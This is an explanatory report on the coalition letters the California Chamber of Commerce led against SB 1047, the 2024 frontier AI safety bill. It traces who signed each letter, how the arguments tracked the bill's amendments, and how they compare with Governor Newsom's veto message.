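# The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition letters against SB 1047

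## SB 1047 and the business groups that opposed it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. From March to September, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business association, led a series of coalition letters against it. A coalition letter states the shared position of all its signers on a bill, and one lead organisation usually writes it.

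In Sacramento, the "sponsors" of a bill are outside groups that propose it or campaign for it. Senator Scott Wiener's office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice as SB 1047's sponsors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. National trade associations also had reason to care about the state bill. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so California's rules would in effect have become the national standard, as Brice (2024) pointed out in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

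### What the bill required

Wiener and the committees amended the bill ten times. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned an existing covered model (adjusted it with additional data) if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation, so a firm training a new model for less than $100 million would have remained exempt regardless of what the agency decided.

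Few companies were near the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes that amount of computing as out of reach for all but a handful of entities. Wiener told the same committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations.

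The bill defined developers' duties in terms of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

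Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

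Before releasing a model, a developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model does).

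The first coalition letter, in March, responded to a version of the bill with two central provisions that were not in the final bill. One would have exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The other would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications.

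"Full shutdown", known in the debate as the "kill switch", meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. The definition in the final text did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran on their own machines.

The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines on a fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Even the smallest such cluster could in principle have performed 10^26 operations, enough to train a covered model, in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, know-your-customer rules required the operator to record who the customer was, how they paid and what the work was for, and to assess whether they meant to train such a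 model. The operator also had to keep those records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

The Attorney General was mainly responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. A developer faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

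SB 1047 included protections for employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Local News Matters reported in August 2024 that existing law mainly protects people who report a violation of state law. The bill went further and covered employees with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks counted as employees.

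The last major part of the bill concerned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The final version called only for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California. Even the consortium depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### From introduction to veto

The action history on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists the committee and floor votes that moved the bill forward.

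| Date (2024) | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | – |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
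| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Presentation to the governor | – |
| 29 September | Veto | – |

No committee member voted against the bill until July. The fairest comparison is between the two Senate floor votes, in which the noes rose from one to nine in three months. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists seven senators as not voting in May, so some of those nine may never have backed the bill. Roll calls also don't show why legislators voted as they did. CalChamber's coalition was far from the only source of pressure on them that summer, since Meta, Google and Microsoft also sent letters.

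### The associations

CalChamber is California's broadest business lobby, with member firms of every size and from most industries. The California Manufacturers and Technology Association (CMTA) is also statewide but narrower, representing manufacturers and technology companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which David Packard of Hewlett-Packard founded in the 1970s, represents employers in and around the valley, including many outside the technology business.

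Three of the other groups work nationally. TechNet is a network of technology CEOs and senior executives that lobbies in Washington and state capitals. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents computing, communications and internet companies. Members of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) include software firms and publishers of data and business information.

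Chamber of Progress is a younger technology-industry group that describes its politics as centre-left and gets its funding from corporate partners. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary staff treated it as an opponent separate from CalChamber's coalition.

A committee's analysis normally ends with a list of the organisations registered as opposing the bill. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents and 41 supporters. Such a list names associations but not their members, so it doesn't show which AI developers backed each one. A company can also pay dues to several of these groups, so the number of names on a letter is a poor measure of how many separate interests it represents.

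### Position letters, floor alerts and veto requests

Organisations put their view of a bill on record by sending a position letter to the committee that is about to hear it. CalChamber's letters follow a set form. For example, *AB 1355 (Ward) Location Privacy* (2025), a coalition letter on a later bill, is addressed to the members of an Assembly committee. Its heading gives the bill, the position ("oppose"), the version of the text and the date of the hearing, which was a week away. The version matters because an objection to one draft may not apply to the next.

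The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* sets a deadline for letters of noon on the Tuesday before the hearing, and staff may leave later letters out of their analysis. The letters are meant to reach that analysis because legislators have it in front of them when they vote. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary staff quoted the coalition's objections to the definition of a covered model and then gave their own view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) did much the same with a later CalChamber letter in June.

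California legislative committees have special rules for coalition letters, known in Sacramento as "NASCAR" letters because their rows of logos resemble the sponsors' logos on racing cars. Under the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), each organisation must name a person responsible for its position. The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee's *Letter Policy* calls for a logo or signature from each organisation. Neither committee heard SB 1047, and rules differ between committees and years, but in general signing takes little effort. A name on a coalition letter is therefore good evidence that the organisation agreed to oppose the bill, but weak evidence that it drafted anything or lobbied anyone.

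Opposition takes two main forms. A group that takes an "oppose" position wants the bill defeated, while one that takes an "oppose unless amended" position offers to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes named changes. In a status report on that year's bills, CalChamber (2024) listed its position on a ban on the herbicide paraquat as "oppose unless amended". It had moved from opposition to neutral on a bill against two rodenticides after amendments in April removed a new right for private parties to sue.

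Lists of registered opposition can blur this difference. The privacy and labour committees both count "oppose unless amended" as plain opposition. According to the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, the Senate Environmental Quality Committee leaves conditional positions off its list. Senate Appropriations Committee staff list neither supporters nor opponents in their fiscal analyses. Readers have to consult an organisation's letter to find out whether it wanted a bill defeated or amended.

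SB 1047's opponents had many occasions to write letters because the bill had ten amended versions and went through six committees. The Senate Human Services Committee requires a new letter whenever a bill changes substantially, while the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee assumes that an organisation's position stands until the organisation sends an update.

*Committee Versus Floor Lobbying* (Micheli, 2026), a guide by a Sacramento lobbyist, notes that committee lobbying concentrates on a small number of legislators and their staff. Before a floor vote, the audience is the whole chamber of 40 senators or 80 Assembly members, and lobbyists turn to floor alerts, which are short flyers for every member's office. *The Use of Floor Alerts in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2022) says their effectiveness usually depends on the time of year.

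After the legislature passes a bill, opponents send the governor a veto request. The California Globe's *California Governor's Role in the Legislative Process* describes the file the governor receives, which contains the bill, letters for and against it, the Senate floor analysis, and recommendations from the Department of Finance and the relevant agency. A governor generally has 12 days to act, but SB 1047 passed in the last days of the session, and Inside Global Tech gave the deadline as 30 September, so opponents had a month to make their case. RCRC's *advocacy letters 2023 2024*, the correspondence list of an association of rural counties, includes letters to a bill's author and to committees, a floor alert, a veto request, and a note thanking the governor for a veto.

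Position letters are public records, but as of March 2026 the legislature did not post them online, and CalMatters (2026) reported that the legislature had refused to send it the letters as they were filed. Anyone may ask legislative staff for the letters on a particular bill and will usually get them. Otherwise the public depends on what committee staff choose to quote in their bill analyses. Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters that some of those analyses were slanted.

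## Who signed the letters and what they asked for

CalChamber's coalition stated its position on SB 1047 in five known documents: letters to two Senate committees in March and May, a letter to an Assembly committee in June, a floor alert in August and a veto request in September. Most of the available copies come from the signers. CCIA (2024) posted the March letter on its website, and SIIA (2024) posted the May letter on its own. Only extracts from the June letter seem to be public.

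Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber policy advocate, signed the March, May and September documents on behalf of every organisation listed. She had worked in the Capitol for nearly ten years, according to CalChamber's staff biography. Her last job there was chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which heard SB 1047 in June.

Accounts of the letters name different organisations as their authors. CalChamber's report on the April hearing presents the March letter as CalChamber's own and doesn't mention the other seven signers. The Senate Judiciary Committee attributed the same letter to a coalition "including the Association of National Advertisers", the first name in the alphabetical list. When SIIA announced the May letter, it wrote that it had joined other organisations in opposing the bill.

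### What the coalition asked for

The first letter, dated 26 March, went to the members of the Senate Judiciary Committee a week before their hearing. The coalition took an "oppose" position and suggested no amendments. It proposed instead that California wait for the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to finish its work. The state could then consider safety protocols tied to the federal standards, the coalition wrote. CalChamber copied the letter to Wiener's office, Senate Republican staff and the governor's legislative office, so Newsom's staff had the coalition's objections six months before the veto.

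The coalition sent its second letter, dated 8 May, to the Senate Appropriations Committee for the 16 May hearing. It still opposed the bill, including the 30 April version, and still wanted California to wait for NIST. Much of the text came from the March letter, so the two organisations that joined in May mostly endorsed existing wording. Because the committee deals with state spending, the coalition also warned that the bill would cost tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year.

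In the May letter, the coalition also assessed the April amendments. One had replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption", which the coalition considered only a change of name. It accepted that others were more substantive, such as those that let the Attorney General choose whether to sue over a violation instead of having to, and required developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees. None of this eased the coalition's concerns, and it thought two changes had made the bill worse by allowing punitive damages and giving the proposed Frontier Model Division more to regulate.

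The coalition argued that standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization should take precedence over the division's. It asked for firmer assurances about how the state would protect developers' confidential information, and suggested that developers keep their safety documents themselves instead of filing them with the state. This was the closest it came to naming changes it wanted, and it didn't offer to drop its opposition in return for any of them.

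The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the third letter in its analysis for the hearing on 18 June. The extracts are undated, but they discuss an exception to the shutdown requirement that was in the 5 June version of the bill, which suggests that CalChamber wrote the letter that month. The tone was slightly milder than in May. The coalition said recent amendments took "important steps" towards meeting the concerns of the open-source community, whose developers release models for others to download and modify, but still argued that the bill made the AI business too risky in California.

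The extracts don't include the June letter's formal request, but the letter almost certainly asked for the bill's defeat, as the two earlier letters did. The committee's list of opponents had a separate heading for "oppose unless amended", and the committee placed CalChamber under plain opposition.

CalChamber's *Floor Alert* of 23 August, five days before the Assembly vote, urged Assembly members to vote no. The coalition acknowledged that recent amendments had dealt with a few concerns, such as the penalty of perjury for false certifications, but wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. It favored a national approach instead, and pointed to draft guidance that the US AI Safety Institute had released in July and to the voluntary safety commitments that many of the coalition's members had made to the White House.

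CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom on 6 September to veto the bill, three days before the legislature formally presented it to him. The coalition wrote for the first time that it would support state action, which could be an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on the federal institute's new standards.

The coalition's offer to support "doing something similar" referred to the executive orders and voluntary commitments it had just praised, not to SB 1047. The coalition didn't name any duty it would accept in a new bill. But the offer gave Newsom a way to veto SB 1047 without rejecting AI regulation altogether, and the coalition stressed that California could still act the following year whatever happened in the November elections.

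### Gaps in the summer record

The known letters went to three of the six committees that heard the bill. If CalChamber also wrote to the Senate Governmental Organization Committee, the Assembly Judiciary Committee or the Assembly Appropriations Committee, those letters don't seem to be online. There may also have been more than one floor alert, since the file name of the August alert on CCIA's website includes the word "Updated".

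CalChamber's own news reports supply only some of the missing information. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee had moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision. The article mentions a "CalChamber-led coalition of business and industry groups" but doesn't name the other members. It also doesn't help in reconstructing a missing letter, because it still describes the positive safety determination as part of the bill, two months after the Assembly privacy committee had moved to abolish what remained of the determination. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), published on 21 August, again mentions the coalition without listing its members.

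These reports are good evidence that CalChamber considered the coalition active throughout the summer. They don't show when anyone joined or left.

### How the list of signers changed

Three of the five documents have a typed list of signers. The floor alert identifies its signers by their logos, and the published extracts from the June letter include no names.

| Organisation | 26 March | 8 May | 6 September |
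|---|---|---|---|
| Association of National Advertisers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CalChamber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil Justice Association of California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insights Association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CMTA | Yes | Yes | – |
| SIIA | Yes | Yes | – |
| California Land Title Association | – | Yes | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | – | Yes | Yes |
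| Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce | – | – | Yes |
| National Association of Women Business Owners, California | – | – | Yes |
| National Venture Capital Association | – | – | Yes |
| San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce | – | – | Yes |
| Tech San Diego | – | – | Yes |
| Technology Councils of North America | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** | **14** |

All 16 signatories are associations, and no AI developer signed under its own name. Several have little to do with building AI models. The Civil Justice Association of California campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses, the Insights Association represents market researchers, and the California Land Title Association represents companies that insure property titles. The coalition also cited objections from start-ups, researchers and academics in its veto request, but none of them signed it.

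Three of the six groups added in September are local business groups from Los Angeles and San Diego. Until then, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had been the only regional organisation on the typed lists. At least one of the six had already opposed the bill. The venture capital association NVCA wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee against it on 6 August (NVCA, 2024), a month before signing CalChamber's letter.

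An organisation's absence from the September list is also hard to interpret. SIIA, for example, is missing from it. SIIA had acknowledged "positive changes" in the version that the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed, a more favourable assessment than the floor alert's, but said in the same statement that its broader concerns remained. It still opposed the bill on 30 August, when it and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents the electronics industry, sent Newsom their own letter asking for a veto (SIIA and CTA, 2024). SIIA may have felt that one letter to the governor was enough.

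CMTA, the manufacturers' association, signed in March and May and was on the Assembly committee's list of opponents in June, but it did not sign the veto request. The request gives no reason. CMTA may have changed its position, sent a separate letter or missed a deadline for signing.

### Registered opposition

An organisation can register its opposition with a committee by signing a joint letter or by sending its own. The committee's staff then list all the names together, without showing who signed which letter. The listed organisations all opposed the bill, but their reasons may have differed. Those that signed a joint letter also endorsed the same arguments.

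The nine opponents that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed in April were the eight signers of the March letter and Chamber of Progress.

By 18 June the Assembly privacy committee listed 19. Ten had signed the May letter, and another was Chamber of Progress. The other eight were:

- Acclamation Insurance Management Services
- Allied Managed Care
- California Fuels and Convenience Alliance
- Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses
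- Consumer Technology Association
- Flasher Barricade Association
- Los Angeles County Business Federation
- National Federation of Independent Business

Some of these eight may have signed CalChamber's June letter, and others may have written separately. None is on the September letter's typed list. The June register and the September letter together name 25 organisations, but only eight others appear in both. The register is therefore not a reliable list of the coalition's members, because it may include groups that never signed a CalChamber letter on this bill and it omits the six that appear only in the September letter.

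Registered opposition more than doubled between April and June, while the number of supporters slipped from 41 to 39.

The June analysis also lists two groups as "oppose unless amended": BSA The Software Alliance, which represents business software companies, and California Life Sciences, which represents biotechnology and medical technology firms. CalChamber's coalition did not take that position in any of its known documents.

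Chamber of Progress is on both registers but on none of the three typed lists of signers. It sent the Senate Judiciary Committee its own letter on 11 March, two weeks before CalChamber's (Chamber of Progress, 2024). The June analysis may have encouraged people to group Chamber of Progress with CalChamber, since its summary names them and TechNet as examples of the trade associations opposed to the bill. At least one group, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, joined both campaigns, signing CalChamber's veto request and the separate letter announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

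## The letters' arguments compared with the bill and the official record

The coalition's main arguments stayed much the same from March to September, though the bill changed a good deal. Some objections were fair when the coalition first raised them but out of date by the time it wrote to Newsom. At least one objection grew stronger as the bill changed.

### Judging a model before training it

In March the coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to make a positive safety determination before training a model, but could only discover its capabilities by training it. The worry was reasonable. Wiener himself told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's performance on any single task is harder to predict from its computing power than its average performance is.

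The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer only had to decide whether it could make the positive determination. If it couldn't, it could still train the model after putting cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place. The staff expected this to be the case for most developers.

They were right about the determination, but another clause did restrict training. A developer without a positive determination could not start training a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer had to judge that risk before the model existed, so this clause would have supported the coalition's case better than the one it cited.

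The April amendments turned the positive safety determination into an optional "limited duty exemption", and the coalition left the catch-22 argument out of its May letter. But in the letter's opening paragraph, the coalition still said the bill required the determination before training.

The June letter repeated the catch-22 argument, this time against the exemption. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection now agreed that developers were in "an impossible position", but the argument was weaker than in March because claiming the exemption was optional. A developer could also qualify before training by showing that its model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and it could test for the exemption again after training. The staff added their own reason for abolishing the exemption, which was that excusing some models above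 the threshold made little sense given the bill's premise that such models were inherently risky.

The coalition thus won the argument, but it is unlikely to have been pleased with the result. With no exemption, the bill required every developer of a covered model to set up a safety programme and assess the risks. However, the June amendments removed the clause that restricted training.

In August Wiener also dropped the requirement to specify tests before training. Developers would instead record their tests before release. CalChamber acknowledged in its floor alert that the amendments had dealt with "the timing of training". In its veto request two weeks later, it mentioned only one improvement, the removal of the perjury penalty.

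### Liability for what other people do with a model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them. Someone could train the model further on chemical or biological weapons data that the company had left out. The coalition thought liability should fall on the person who meant to do harm. If it fell on developers, they might stop publishing large models, and the start-ups and researchers who build on those models would suffer. The coalition therefore said the bill would hurt more than "Big Tech", though Wiener pointed out that most start-ups would have had no new duties.

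In August and September, CalChamber compared AI developers to engine makers. It asked readers to imagine a law requiring engine makers to guarantee that nobody would ever use their engines in an unreasonably dangerous car. Under that law, the makers would be "automatically liable" for any harm, even if the engine had no defect.

The coalition had good reason to be concerned about the early versions of the bill. In the March version, a model's hazardous capabilities included those that appeared only after outside experts had modified it. That version also required developers to take reasonable steps to stop people from turning their models into harmful ones.

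In June the Assembly committee's staff also raised doubts about the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that defined a covered model. The staff compared this with figures for OpenAI's GPT-4. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million of that amount, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They kept the threshold but let the state revise it from 2027.

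The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described reasonable care as the most common standard in existing liability law. To decide whether a developer had met the standard, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with similar developers.

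The final text also excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled". In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if a criminal made a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

The engine analogy therefore misdescribes the bill that Newsom received. Developers would have been liable only if they broke one of the bill's duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care or by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" did not require a guarantee either, since the June text said that the term did not mean certainty. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

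But the coalition's objection that developers had to consider how other people might modify their models remained valid after every amendment. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some chance of misuse remained. The bill did allow some risk, since it prohibited release only when the risk was "unreasonable", but developers would have had to wait for regulators and courts to clarify which risks were unreasonable.

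Read literally, the final text's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would have left out the cheap modifications that worried both the coalition and the Assembly staff. The omission was probably a drafting error, and CalChamber didn't raise it in the floor alert or the veto request.

CalChamber was less careful when it wrote that the definition of critical harm included "automated phishing campaigns". Under the final text, a phishing campaign would have counted only if it did damage on the scale of the bill's other critical harms.

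#### Shutdown and open source

The coalition's objection to the shutdown requirement had more effect. In March the requirement covered all copies and derivatives of a model on all computers, but no developer could shut down copies that people had downloaded. By June the bill contained an exclusion that depended on the terms of the model's licence, and the coalition complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret.

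The Assembly committee's amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model, and exempted derivative models outside the developers' control from the requirement. Committee staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". The final bill also exempted copies of the original model that the developer didn't control. CalChamber still objected to "kill switches" in September, and didn't mention that the requirement no longer applied to downloaded copies.

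Other critics also doubted that the amended bill was safe for open source. Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI called the August amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Much of the relief came from the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which helped people who adapt existing models. A company that published the weights of a covered model, as Meta might have done with a future version of Llama, still had to assess what others could turn it into.

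### Computing power as a measure of risk

The coalition argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. It said the bill would not cover a small model built for malicious purposes, while the developer of a harmless large model would bear the full cost of compliance. The coalition also predicted in March that the threshold would be obsolete within a year.

Wiener replied that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing power used to train them. He said tests of existing models had shown warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so it was prudent to test anything substantially larger. On this view, the threshold only determined which developers had to check their models for danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure of 10^26 operations for its reporting requirements. In September, the coalition told Newsom that many of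 its members had supported that order.

The March bill also covered smaller models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The coalition objected that this clause was too vague. Senate staff agreed that it lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

The coalition did not contradict itself by calling one part of the definition too narrow and another too vague, but Wiener could not easily satisfy both objections. By June the clause was gone, and a new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs to meet the definition. That made the definition clearer and narrower. In August and September the coalition complained that the bill still relied on computing power and cost instead of capability. But a capability test would have brought back the problem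 of judging a model before training it and the dispute about benchmarks.

The Assembly committee's staff accepted that the threshold might prove too high or too low. Models trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or those trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The staff therefore gave the proposed Frontier Model Division the power to revise the number of operations, starting in 2027.

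Later evidence supports the coalition's claim that the threshold was too narrow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, whose training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's initial threshold. But R1 was a general-purpose model from a leading developer, so it is weak evidence about the small malicious models the coalition had warned about. R1's performance is also a reason for a broader law, which the coalition never requested.

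### Checks on cloud customers

The coalition objected that the know-your-customer duties would force cloud companies to collect personal data and predict what their customers were planning. It warned that customers might leave American providers as a result. In March it asked who "operates" a cluster if one company owns the machines and another owns the software that runs them. In May it added that federal agencies were already developing similar rules, so cloud companies might have to follow two different sets.

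Wiener's stated purpose was to prevent "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI.

In the veto request, CalChamber quoted the bill as making operators predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". That wording was accurate in March, but the Assembly committee's June amendments changed "deploy" to "train", and the California Legislature's final text also has "train". CalChamber had made the same mistake in its floor alert of 23 August, by which time the legislature had published four amended versions since the June hearing, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The sentence around the quotation is nearly identical to one in the March letter, so CalChamber probably copied it without checking the new text.

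The error made the duty seem broader than it was, because companies may deploy a model without training it. But the main objection still applied, since operators would have had to assess their customers' intentions either way.

The coalition also overlooked a change that partly addressed its privacy concern. The final bill let operators take steps to avoid collecting personal information they wouldn't otherwise collect, such as asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. Operators would still have had to record payment details and internet addresses.

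### Waiting for federal standards

The coalition argued for federal action because AI models cross state borders and NIST was already writing guidelines for testing them. It said a separate California standard might confuse developers and raise their costs without making anyone safer. The federal government was doing real work on the problem at the time. The 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests.

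Wiener doubted that the White House and Congress would act together, and argued that no state was better placed to act than California. The Senate Judiciary staff saw less conflict with federal policy than the coalition did. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. The staff concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had committed to safeguards similar to the bill's. The coalition took the same promises as evidence that a state law was unnecessary, though California could have enforced the law, unlike the promises.

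The final bill also required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where federal law overrode it. The coalition described the institute's work as "draft guidance" in August but as newly released "safety standards" in its September letter.

The federal measures that the coalition had relied on did not last in their original form. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, with more emphasis on American competitiveness and on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

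The coalition couldn't have known this in September 2024, but it did consider the election, urging Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes" push California into a hasty law. The coalition underestimated how fragile the federal policy was, since a new president could revoke the order without Congress. After the veto, Legal Dive quoted Wiener as saying that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

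### What changed in August

Wiener announced his last major set of amendments on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill. Calvin's overview explains the main changes.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about compliance | Penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty in the bill |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |
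| Board of Frontier Models | 5 members | 9 members |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | General power to seek court orders |
| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Specific tests | Described before training | Recorded before release |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | No duties below $10 million |
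| Prices | Uniform public price schedule | No such requirement |

Some of these changes answered complaints from the coalition, which had objected to the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division since March and had warned about court-ordered deletion of models. But Wiener seems to have been responding mainly to other critics. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted him as saying that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Anthropic had proposed in July that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred.

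CalChamber took the opposite view, writing that the amendments had missed "the vast majority" of the bill's core problems. They disagreed partly about which concerns were central. Anthropic had asked for specific changes, while the coalition's basic complaint was that California should regulate the uses of AI and not its development. No change to the penalties, the safety standard or the oversight body could meet that objection, which explains why CalChamber called the bill "broken at its core". Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had also told the Los Angeles Times that it was a hard bill to "red line and fix".

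Even so, the coalition didn't always adjust its claims when the bill changed. In May it warned of tens of millions of dollars in costs to the state, including the expense of setting up the Frontier Model Division. In September, after the division had been removed from the bill, it repeated the figure but based it on tax revenue that California might lose if AI businesses suffered. It gave no calculation in either letter.

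### The governor's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons that partly matched the coalition's. He mainly objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This criticism was close to the coalition's argument for regulating uses. Like the coalition, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance.

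Newsom disagreed with the coalition on other points. The coalition had written in its veto request that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" and had called for a national approach. Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He didn't give liability or open source as a reason for the veto, although both were prominent in the coalition's letters. He also didn't criticise the know-your-customer duties or the shutdown requirement in his veto message.

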